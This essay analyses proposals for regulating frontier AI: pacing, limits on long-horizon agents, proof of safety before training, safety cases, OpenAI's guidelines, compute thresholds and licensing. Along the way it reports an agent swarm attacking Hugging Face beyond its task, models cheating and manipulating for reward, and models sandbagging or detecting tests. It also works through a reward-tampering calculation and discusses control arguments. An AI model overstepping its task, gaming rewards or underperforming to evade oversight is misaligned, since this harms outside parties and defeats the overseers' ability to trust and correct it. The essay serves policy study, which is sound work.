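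Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made a related proposal that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

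Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give independent evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices and training. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this would need government support because they are legally difficult.
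- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei and Bengio now agree on more than they did in 2023. Both treat the attack on Hugging Face as a warning about stronger systems, and both want outsiders to verify what companies claim. But Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and evaluators would confirm it. He hopes to do this without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. Bengio thinks training should not begin until the developer has demonstrated safety. His plan could therefore stop a company for years if nobody finds a way to do that, whereas Amodei speaks of gaining "an extra year or two".

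They also disagree about the race between companies. Amodei's second and third steps assume that developers need coordination to slow down very far. Bengio told the Security Council that the companies' own choices created the race and that they could slow down today, though he warned against counting on it. He is probably right not to count on it because, as Rodriguez explains, each company that waits loses customers and researchers to its rivals, and if AI takes over AI research, a company that pauses for a month could lose several months' progress.

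Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when Bengio signed the open letter asking for one. He argues that the models were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive anyone much, so studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. This objection is reasonable if the only purpose of a pause is research, but weaker if the purpose is to give institutions time to prepare, since Bengio warned the Senate that regulators might need more than five years.

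Those institutions would provide what Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls capability restraint, the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote for himself. A society can have capability restraint without using it at a given moment, and it may lack it just when it needs it. Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to brake later, when it matters more.

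### What the limits would cost

The most immediate objection is that reinforcement learning has become part of ordinary training, so banning it would stop most frontier research, including training intended to make models safer. The role of reinforcement learning changed quickly. In a podcast interview recorded on 6 September 2024, Cohen described the language models of the time as an "unholy hybrid" that technically counted as reinforcement learners but owed their strength to imitating human text. Six days later, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason through problems at length.

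But the same development strengthens Bengio's reason for singling out the method. Christiano, who helped invent the use of reinforcement learning from human ratings in language models, says that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, a ban would sacrifice much of the models' usefulness, because the same method produces both the usefulness and the danger. Bengio's 2023 wording would allow a milder rule, since he asked for either strict requirements or bans, and only for highly advanced systems.

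A law restricting agents also needs a definition of "agent" that a court can apply. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, describes several kinds and levels of agency. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration*, a taxonomy for governing autonomous AI, distinguishes between what an agent's design allows, what its operator permits and what it actually does. An agent might be able to run code and rewrite its own configuration but have permission only for routine tasks. The taxonomy classifies agents by what their design allows, because no one can guarantee that permissions and monitoring will restrain a capable agent.

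The *Science* definition also depends on what a system was designed to do, which creates a loophole. Suppose a company trains a model to answer questions and carry out short programming jobs. A customer then connects it to a bank account, tells it to maximise the profits of an online shop over five years, and runs it in a loop. Together they have made something very close to a long-term planner, although the company never designed one and the customer didn't train anything. A workable law would have to cover the complete system and establish which of them is responsible for it.

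In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes regulating agents by how autonomously they operate. He accepts that agents with long-term planning and strategic abilities could cause human extinction. But he objects to using the scale of computation as a proxy for that danger, because an agent may owe its abilities mainly to the computation it performs after training, while it works on a problem. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly argues that regulators would find it harder to see who was building the most capable models if progress no longer depended on ever larger pretraining runs, which need scarce chips and a great deal of energy. A fixed compute limit also becomes less effective as efficiency improves, which Rodriguez compares to limiting a car's fuel while its engineers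 keep improving the engine.

Agents also account for much of AI's commercial value. People want AI that books the trip or fixes the software, not just advice on how to do it themselves. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and sees a moral downside to not building it. Defenders of a slowdown can answer that today's models would remain available and that companies are far from exhausting their uses. That reply works for a limit on future capabilities but not for a ban on reinforcement learning as such, which would also stop developers from improving agents that are nowhere near able to escape human control.

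Even if one country limits autonomous agents, rivals abroad might build them. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, considers stronger regulation urgent but thinks the race with China makes it harder to slow down, according to GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026). Bengio answers that everyone loses such a race, and he has called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, as BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reported. His point holds if the winner cannot control what it has built. A government that expects to keep control, or thinks the danger is small, has no such reason to stop, and persuading it may be harder than verifying a treaty. Better security would help in either case. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that China is already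 stealing model weights from American companies. If so, the United States has already lost some of the lead that opponents of a slowdown want to protect.

No major jurisdiction has come close to adopting the 2024 proposal. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI but does not ban building a capable long-term planner. In the United States, President Trump opposes both pacing AI development and binding regulation. After the November 2026 elections, Wiblin expected that an AI bill could get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, but could not easily get the 67 there and 290 in the House needed to override a veto. Representative Yassamin Ansari called that month for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*.

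### Is there a usable line?

The best reply to most of these objections is to limit the combination of high capability and a long planning horizon, and leave other agents alone. The calculation in the previous section helps to explain why the horizon matters. There, honest work earned an average of 0.6 per step, tampering earned 1, and γ determined how much later rewards counted. Now suppose that the agent must first spend T steps preparing, during which it earns nothing, and that it is then certain to succeed. Tampering is the better plan only if

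γᵀ > 0.6

With the discount factor γ at 0.99, the agent gains from tampering if the preparation takes up to 50 steps. At 0.9 the limit falls to four steps, because a lower γ gives less weight to later rewards.

Cohen has designed a stricter version, which he calls Boxed Myopic AI. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it receives during the session. When the person presses a button to leave, the session ends before the door opens. The agent may be able to predict how its advice will affect the outside world, but those effects come too late to change its reward. Cohen concedes that such an agent would be inconvenient for some purposes because it could not interact rapidly with the economy.

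The calculation also shows why a short horizon isn't enough. A very capable agent might do in four steps what a weaker one does in fifty, so the permitted horizon would have to shrink as capability grows, and a regulator would still have to measure capability. Compute is becoming a less reliable proxy for it, and direct tests can mislead. Researchers have caught models deliberately underperforming when a good result would have prevented their deployment.

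The goal a model learns may also not match the time horizon that developers set in training. The game-playing agent that ran past its coin had learned something its developers did not intend, and a model trained only on short tasks could in principle learn a lasting goal. More simply, a user can give a model a lasting goal by writing it in the instructions.

For these reasons the line is clear only at the extremes. It would forbid an extremely capable reinforcement learner built to maximise something over years, and permit a small model that sorts invoices. Today's frontier agents lie in between, and a criminal ban that left their status unclear would be unfair to developers and easy to evade. The same two criteria would work better for deciding which projects deserve closer scrutiny. A developer can report how long its training tasks last, how far ahead it counts rewards and how much compute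 it uses. An inspector can check those answers against the company's records, although no record yet shows what goal the model has learned.

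## Proof of safety before training and release

Even after reading a developer's records, an inspector may not know whether its system is dangerous. Bengio's primary recommendation to the Senate in December 2023 was that the government presume an AI system unsafe until its developer demonstrates otherwise, if the system could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The developer would have to do this both before full training and before deployment. The law already takes this approach to new drugs, whereas companies may go ahead with most products unless somebody finds a fault.

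He also wanted governments to be able to stop the development or deployment of an advanced model, and regulators to have a "secure one-way off-switch". He did not explain how the switch would work, but he said the developer should not be the only one to hold it, because it might have told the system to do harm or might be profiting too much to turn it off. The switch would be much less useful against a system that had already copied itself to other computers. Attackers would also target the switch, since they could use it to shut down a service that hospitals or banks rely on.

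That July, Bengio had proposed that developers document their methods and safety analysis before training, before deployment and throughout the system's use, so that independent auditors could check them. Before training, a developer can present only its plans for data, compute and containment, along with results from smaller models, because there is no finished model to test. Bengio asks for proof before "full training", which seems to leave room for the small runs that supply those results. Before deployment, auditors can examine the model itself. Later assessments are necessary because customers connect the model to new tools and the developer often keeps training it.

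### The October 2023 paper

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) had already made proof of safety part of a wider plan. It first appeared that October under a slightly different title, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The paper estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, and asks large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Some of the money would go to fundamental problems, such as understanding how models work internally. The rest would help governments manage the risks, for example by better predicting dangerous capabilities before training.

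The paper does not base the figure of one third on an estimate of what this research would cost, so the figure is best read as a statement of priorities. Compliance would also be hard to audit. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and also easier to sell, so a company could count the expense as either safety research or product development.

Bengio and colleagues want strict requirements to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and to relax if progress slows. External auditors would have access to a model's internals from the start of development. They could also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to bring out abilities that ordinary tests miss. Governments would need the power to halt development if a model shows worrying capabilities.

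The central document would be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) follows safety engineering in defining this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Engineers begin the safety case when development starts and update it until the system is retired. Under Bengio and his co-authors' plan, developers would write the safety case, and governments would decide how much risk is acceptable and employ experts to look for mistakes.

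The co-authors think people who disagree about the future of AI could still agree on this rule, because a system with limited capabilities is easier to prove safe. Someone who expects progress to stall should therefore expect the rule to add little burden. This is a good argument as long as regulators accept simple evidence for simple systems.

### Why agency shifts the burden

Ordinary software companies can repair faults as users report them, because most faults are visible and do limited damage. If a capable agent conceals a dangerous goal, users may not see the fault, and the damage may not be limited. If the regulator has to find a fault before acting, the agents that hide their faults best will pass. Reversing the burden of proof would require developers to show that an agent is safe, even when no one has found a fault in it.

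A simple calculation shows why it matters whether a failure can be undone. Let B be what society loses if it blocks a safe system, L what it loses if it approves a dangerous one, and p the probability that the system is dangerous. Approval is the better choice only if

pL < (1 − p)B, or p < B/(B + L)

If a catastrophe would be exactly as bad as losing the system's benefits, society should approve any system that is more likely safe than dangerous. If the catastrophe would be 999 times worse, the probability of catastrophe has to be below one in a thousand. Nobody can estimate that probability so precisely for a frontier model, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

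The developer is also better placed to prove safety, because it has the training data, the intermediate versions of the model and the staff who saw what went wrong. Bengio told the Senate that it would be undesirable for the government to have to uncover the problems, whereas a duty to prove safety would give companies a strong reason to invest in safety research.

This last argument applies to any complicated product, including drugs, and does not depend on agency. The danger of misuse alone would justify proof before release. Proof before training is harder to justify without the danger of autonomous agents, because outsiders cannot yet use the model unless they steal it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, add a practical reason for acting early: companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, to speed up their own research,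 before any regulator sees them.

### How far the drug comparison goes

Bengio wants a rule for AI something like the one Congress set for new drugs in 1962, which required companies to prove that a drug works and get the regulator's explicit approval before selling it. Until 1938, American companies could sell a new drug without first showing the government that it was safe. After a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety, but they could begin selling if the regulator did not object in time. Congress adopted the stricter 1962 rule after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States.

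A drug company pays for its own trials. It usually tests the drug on animals first, then on a few dozen volunteers, and finally on hundreds or thousands of patients. The regulator reviews the results and can withdraw the drug later. AI developers could fairly easily copy this gradual increase in exposure by giving a model to a few users first and extending access as evidence accumulates.

The comparison with drug approval works less well in other respects. A drug company seeks approval for a particular condition and dose, but nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model. A drug's serious side effects usually harm only some patients, because patients react differently. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a trick that defeats one copy's safeguards may work on millions. A model might also behave better during testing, which a drug cannot do. The International AI Safety Report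 of 2026 warned, according to Transformer, that models increasingly detect when people are studying them.

Drug regulators generally control when a compound is first given to a person, not whether a laboratory can make it. Bengio wants developers to prove safety earlier, before they have made the finished product. This is more like the case-by-case review of gain-of-function research.

Drug regulators also approve medicines with terrible side effects if the disease is worse. Bengio asked in 2023 for systems to be "sufficiently safe", but did not say how much risk a benefit such as a cure for cancer would justify. The patient who takes the risk of a drug is usually the one who hopes to benefit, whereas a dangerous AI system could harm people who never used it or agreed to it. The comparison with drugs is a good argument for making companies produce evidence of safety, but it doesn't show what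 evidence they could produce.

### What would count as proof?

A developer can argue that its model cannot do serious harm even if it tries. This was often plausible for early models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that the models of the time lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, including irreversible loss of control, so capability tests were enough. The argument weakens as models become more capable. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its own safety framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

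If the model is able to do harm, the developer can argue either that safeguards would stop it (a control argument) or that the model is aligned and would not try. Both arguments are currently weak. Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 to show that scheming by its model could not lead to severe harm inside the company. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) concludes that the case was not sound, because its original authors and later reviewers had raised doubts that nobody had resolved. The developers had presented it as an argument that the model was unable to do harm, but it assumed human oversight, which made it a control argument. The 2026 paper also found no alignment-based safety case that a customer could rely on when building a product with another developer's model.

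Tests can miss dangerous failures even when a model is honest. Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, points out that a failure may be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in every 100,000 tasks. There is about a 90% chance that 10,000 independent tests would reveal no failures, but the model would fail around 100 times in ten million tasks. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 tests with no failures. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way in both.

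*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

The effect of Bengio's rule depends on the standard of proof. If a regulator demands near-certainty that a powerful agent will never cause a catastrophe, the rule bans such agents until the science improves, because no developer can currently provide that proof. Bengio might accept this for the most dangerous systems, since he told the Senate that uncontrollable AI must never be built. But legislators should then debate the rule as a ban and consider what society would lose. If the regulator accepts any well-written argument, the rule adds paperwork without making AI safer.

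The second danger is familiar from other industries. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all fourteen people on board. Its safety case had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazards they were supposed to find. Kierans and colleagues cite similar research on Japan's nuclear industry, which went through the formal procedures before the Fukushima disaster while practising "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

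David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's safety framework before leaving the company, and he thinks rules alone will not be enough. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports his view that OpenAI moves too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care. He wants frontier laboratories to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error.

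A regulator could avoid both a ban and empty paperwork by first asking for proof of safeguards that companies could demonstrate now. An auditor can check whether training computers have a route to the internet, whether anyone can alter an agent's logs, and whether a training run stops when staff ignore an alarm. Such safeguards limit what a model can do even if it has learned the wrong goal.

### OpenAI's guidelines

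OpenAI took up much of this approach after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally the documents would amount to full safety cases, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

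卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would decide whether to proceed with a training run. The team responsible for the run writes the safety case, and someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review both documents, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody answers a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. After a serious incident, the company would publish its findings.

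The dissenting report is a sensible precaution against repeating the mistake made with the Nimrod, but everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to finish the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) went further and announced that a model now needs a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release.

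On 16 November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

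On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Bengio made a similar request three years earlier. The main difference is that Bengio wants a government to judge the evidence, while OpenAI left enforcement and the role of governments open, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

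OpenAI would decide when new proof is due partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n fragments that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n]

A model that gives every correct fragment of text a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options. Better models have lower perplexity. The score also depends on the text and on how the model divides it into fragments, which makes it difficult to compare companies' models. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts this and also accepts that perplexity does not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures. Perplexity might still help a regulator notice that a model is more capable than the last one, but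 it is not evidence that the model is safe.

### What the law requires

The main rules in late 2026 ask for much less than Bengio does:

| Rule | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Applies since August 2025 | Risk assessment and documentation, but no prior approval |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Disclosure |
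| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | A framework for independent evaluation and audit |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls and outside audit, with no legal penalty |

The European rules come closest to requiring a safety case. They presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, as Kierans and colleagues explain. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also send regulators a report before release explaining why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, but they do not have to wait for approval. The European Commission can demand changes or restrict a model, but it has to find the problem first.

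California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report on each new model when they release it. A company can comply without convincing anybody that the model is safe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European requirements, mainly covers released models. In some cases it also covers models used only inside the company, for risks that arise when a system gets around human oversight. Bengio would want the most evidence at this early stage, before a model is released.

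The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to Bengio's proposal. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version follows California's approach of published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

SB 813 and AB 1405 address the shortage of independent people to check companies' claims. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that the two laws establish a framework for outside evaluation and audits. Any system of proof will need such auditors, but having them does not oblige a developer to satisfy them before it starts training.

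The White House accord commits six companies to oversight that includes internal controls and an external auditor. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, but nobody can enforce it in court. Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by September, when Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked it for mandatory testing standards and independent assessments in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane also promised the company's continued support for state laws in the meantime.

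### Who would pay

Critics of such rules argue that small firms and universities cannot afford the lawyers and safety teams that large companies can. Reliable figures on these costs are scarce. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security. The company also described significant costs and delays from securing its research systems, but gave no amount. OpenAI is one of the richest developers, and there is no comparable estimate for a start-up or a university laboratory.

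Bengio and his co-authors reply that the strictest scrutiny should fall on the few most powerful systems, trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and that small, predictable models and low-risk academic research should be spared undue bureaucracy. Very few academic groups will come near the thresholds in European or Californian law. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training a model to the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs around $14 million. California's threshold is ten times higher, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

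Stuart Russell, a co-author, was less patient with the complaint that regulation stifles innovation. "There are more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies," he said in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). The comparison is fair as a complaint about priorities, but standards for a clean kitchen are clearer than standards for safe AI. Kierans and colleagues give a better reply, using aviation as their example. They argue that requiring thorough documentation and outside checks for aircraft software helped innovation by making it clearer who would be liable for what.

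Small developers will not stay exempt automatically. As chips get cheaper, more organisations will be able to train models above a fixed threshold. If regulators lower the threshold because smaller models have become more capable, the rules will also cover some of these organisations. Bengio told the Senate that the limit would have to change with the efficiency of the technology and with what researchers learn about safety. A university might then have to write a safety case for a model it could not have trained a few years earlier, and it would need either public money or a much simpler procedure than OpenAI's.

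## Registration and licensing of frontier developers

Registration requires a developer to tell the government that a model exists or is in training. Otherwise, the developer could avoid any duty to prove the model safe, because the government might not know about it. Registration lets the developer proceed without approval, while licensing makes it wait for permission, which the government can refuse or later withdraw.

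Some schemes called "registration" are much stricter than the word suggests. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper Bengio cited in his Senate testimony that July, describes two American examples. Companies with publicly traded shares register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can effectively end that trading by revoking the registration. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs or toxins register under the Federal Select Agent Program, and must then undergo security assessments, follow handling rules and accept inspections. Registration works as a licence whenever nobody may go ahead without it and the government can revoke it.

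### What Bengio asked for

According to Information Age's *AI development needs state control, says pioneer*, Bengio told the BBC in May 2023 that AI companies needed to register with the government, which must be able to audit them as it audits makers of aircraft, cars and drugs. He also thought that people who develop AI should have ethical training, as doctors do.

His Senate testimony two months later contained three separate requests:

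- Developers would register advanced AI systems trained with more than a specified amount of compute.
- Companies and people with access to highly capable systems would need licences. The government would monitor the systems and those who work with them, and check that they follow established procedures for reducing risk.
- Once a model passed a critical level of competence, only licensed people and organisations could obtain its source code and weights.

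Bengio did not say how much compute or competence he had in mind. He preferred laws that state broad objectives and leave the details to regulations, which officials can change quickly. His example was Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which died in Parliament in January 2025. He also wanted a United Nations agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to standardise access permissions across countries.

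Bengio compared access to frontier AI both to an airline pilot's licence and to a national security clearance. A pilot's licence depends mainly on published standards, and a candidate who fails the test can retake it, whereas a clearance depends much more on officials' judgement of a person's character and loyalties. US clearances are normally open only to citizens, so a similar rule for AI would exclude many of the researchers who now work in the country.

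Bengio's wording does not specify who would need such a licence. He probably meant people who can copy a model's weights or run it without its safeguards, not the hundreds of millions who can use a capable system through a chatbot. Vetting people with that deeper access would make theft and deliberate misuse less likely. It would do less to prevent loss of control, because a skilled and honest engineer can still train an agent that learns the wrong goal.

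*Frontier AI Regulation* distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it. The deployment licence resembles drug approval. The paper also considers a development licence because a model can be dangerous before its release if it is stolen or used internally. To get one, a developer might have to secure its models against theft, keep a register of incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. Experimental aircraft similarly need a special certificate before anyone may test them. The paper nevertheless says licensing may be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023, and reserves it for activities where evidence points to large-scale harm and other rules seem inadequate.

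### Where a compute threshold falls

By the estimate of 6 FLOP per weight per token, training a model with a trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A training run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is nine times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but just below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that President Biden set in an executive order of October 2023. The model's developer would have had to notify the European Commission but not the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

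Many models now use only some of their weights for each token, and the formula should count only those weights. If the model in the example used a tenth of its weights for each token, its training would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would fall below the European threshold too.

A fixed threshold also covers fewer models of a given capability as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for the same capability falls by two-thirds each year, the example model would require 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 10²⁵ after two. From then on, a developer could train an equally capable model without crossing the European threshold.

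Estimates of this gain differ widely. Kapoor and Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, point out that training an image classifier to a given standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. At that rate, a factor of about 1.7 a year, the example model would take four years to reach the European threshold. For language models, researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. With that range, the wait could be anywhere between sixteen months and three years and eight months.

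Whether a regulator should lower the threshold in response depends on the danger. Help with making a biological virus may be just as dangerous in two years, unless defences against it improve. An agent that can break through today's computer security may be fairly harmless once defenders have better systems. Lowering the threshold would keep the danger from viruses under control, but would also require smaller companies and universities to get licences. Leaving it unchanged would spare them that, but would let anyone acquire capabilities that used to require a licence.

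### The link to autonomous agents

Compute is a rough measure of general capability, which Bengio called raw intellectual power, but it doesn't show whether a system pursues goals. Under a compute threshold, LawZero would need the same licence to train a non-agentic model with 10²⁶ FLOP as a company training an agent with the same amount of compute. A smaller agent with access to a bank's computers might not need a licence.

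A regulator that approves individual models may also miss the dangers of systems built from them. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* (May 2023) warned that a model that is harmless on its own could become an important part of a dangerous system. Its example was AutoGPT, which worked badly at the time. The objection is more serious now because a customer can build a capable agent from a model long after the regulator has approved it.

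Bengio can defend licensing non-agentic models because he accepts that somebody could turn one into an agent. Even if nobody does, a person can misuse a powerful model that has no goals. So licensing by compute rests on the premise that high general capability is dangerous whoever or whatever directs it. To target agents, a government would need further criteria, such as the length of the training tasks and the tools the model will have, and a licence could set conditions on both.

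### Whether a government could enforce it

Kapoor and Narayanan object first that malicious developers would ignore the law and train without a licence. A government could require data centres to report customers who use large amounts of computing power. But as training gets cheaper, the government would have to monitor smaller and smaller customers and secure unprecedented international cooperation. Their example is Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of the time, which was trained on fewer than 400 chips over two months. They estimate that this cost less than $1 million.

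Training is much harder to hide at the frontier. The model of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 29,000 chips for three months if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A government has a fair chance of detecting a project of that size from the project's chip purchases and electricity use. However, Falcon took only about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the same formula. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a project the size of Falcon will be able to match the larger model's capability in five to six years.

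This roughly agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan, who conceded that licensing above a high threshold might be more feasible but thought it would gain a few years at most. Bengio would consider a few years worthwhile. In September 2026 he said that "society needs time", The Straits Times reported. The value of the delay depends on what governments do with it, because if they only issue licences, many more people will later have the same capability.

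Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, question whether rules for models would prevent the harms that people fear. They discuss an MIT exercise in which chatbots took an hour to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens to students with no scientific training. Browsing Wikipedia turned up much the same pointers. Guha and colleagues suggest that controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials may therefore work better than controls on language models. They also note that around 2010 people feared amateurs would use synthetic biology to make new pathogens at home, but the amateur movement turned out to be far more benign.

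The Wikipedia comparison concerns chatbots from 2023, so it cannot show how much the models of 2026 would help an attacker. It is also weaker when applied to agents, because an encyclopaedia can't order the materials or break into a computer, even if it contains the same information as a model.

Guha and colleagues' doubts about how registration would be administered have held up better. They argue that the criteria for registration may not track risk, and that a registry would face a large volume of entries, evasion and poor coordination between agencies. They add that registration could undermine independent evaluation. This might happen if an outside researcher had to register every modified copy of a model made for testing. These criticisms do not come only from people who dislike regulation, since one of the co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had also co-written an essay calling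 for a national registry of large AI models, which Bengio cited in his testimony.

Regulators must also decide what a licence covers. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that drug-style approval fits frontier AI badly, partly because the regulated product is hard to define. A model might be the weights alone or the weights plus the developer's filters and tools, and any of these may change every month. Requiring new approval for every change could delay urgent safety repairs, but requiring it for none could soon leave the company selling a product that the regulator never examined.

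Guha and colleagues also think it is hard to write standards that do not depend on how people will use a model. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that a single AI regulator could duplicate or contradict the work of existing agencies, and that even a term like "dangerous capabilities" has no obvious meaning. It favours outside audits and compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, which would let the government learn about risks without greatly expanding its staff. Bengio now wants incident reporting as well. Incident reports help governments learn from small failures, but a government that relied on them alone would learn about large failures only after one had happened.

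### Who would hold the licences

Kapoor and Narayanan's other main objection is that licensing would leave the best models in the hands of a few companies. Thousands of applications would depend on the same model, and one security flaw could expose them all. If many employers used it to screen job applicants, it might wrongly reject the same person for every job. Its developer would also have great influence over which opinions people hear. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have a varied group of academics, companies and non-governmental organisations build and test the leading models.

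A licence that cannot be enforced is unlikely to be a strong barrier to competition, because unlicensed developers' products will compete with licensed ones. Both objections can hold only if the rule stops universities and honest start-ups but not criminals and foreign laboratories, which is possible and would be the worst outcome. A high threshold makes this less likely, because few universities or start-ups could afford to cross it.

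Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research and teaching group fast.ai, objected mainly that licensing and surveillance would concentrate power. His essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation* published the same month, argued that they would give a few organisations full access to the most powerful models and everyone else a restricted product. He compared this to earlier attempts to keep knowledge and power among an elite, which the Enlightenment had resisted. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses and leave development open, because a general-purpose model, like a computer, has too many uses for its maker to guarantee that none will do harm.

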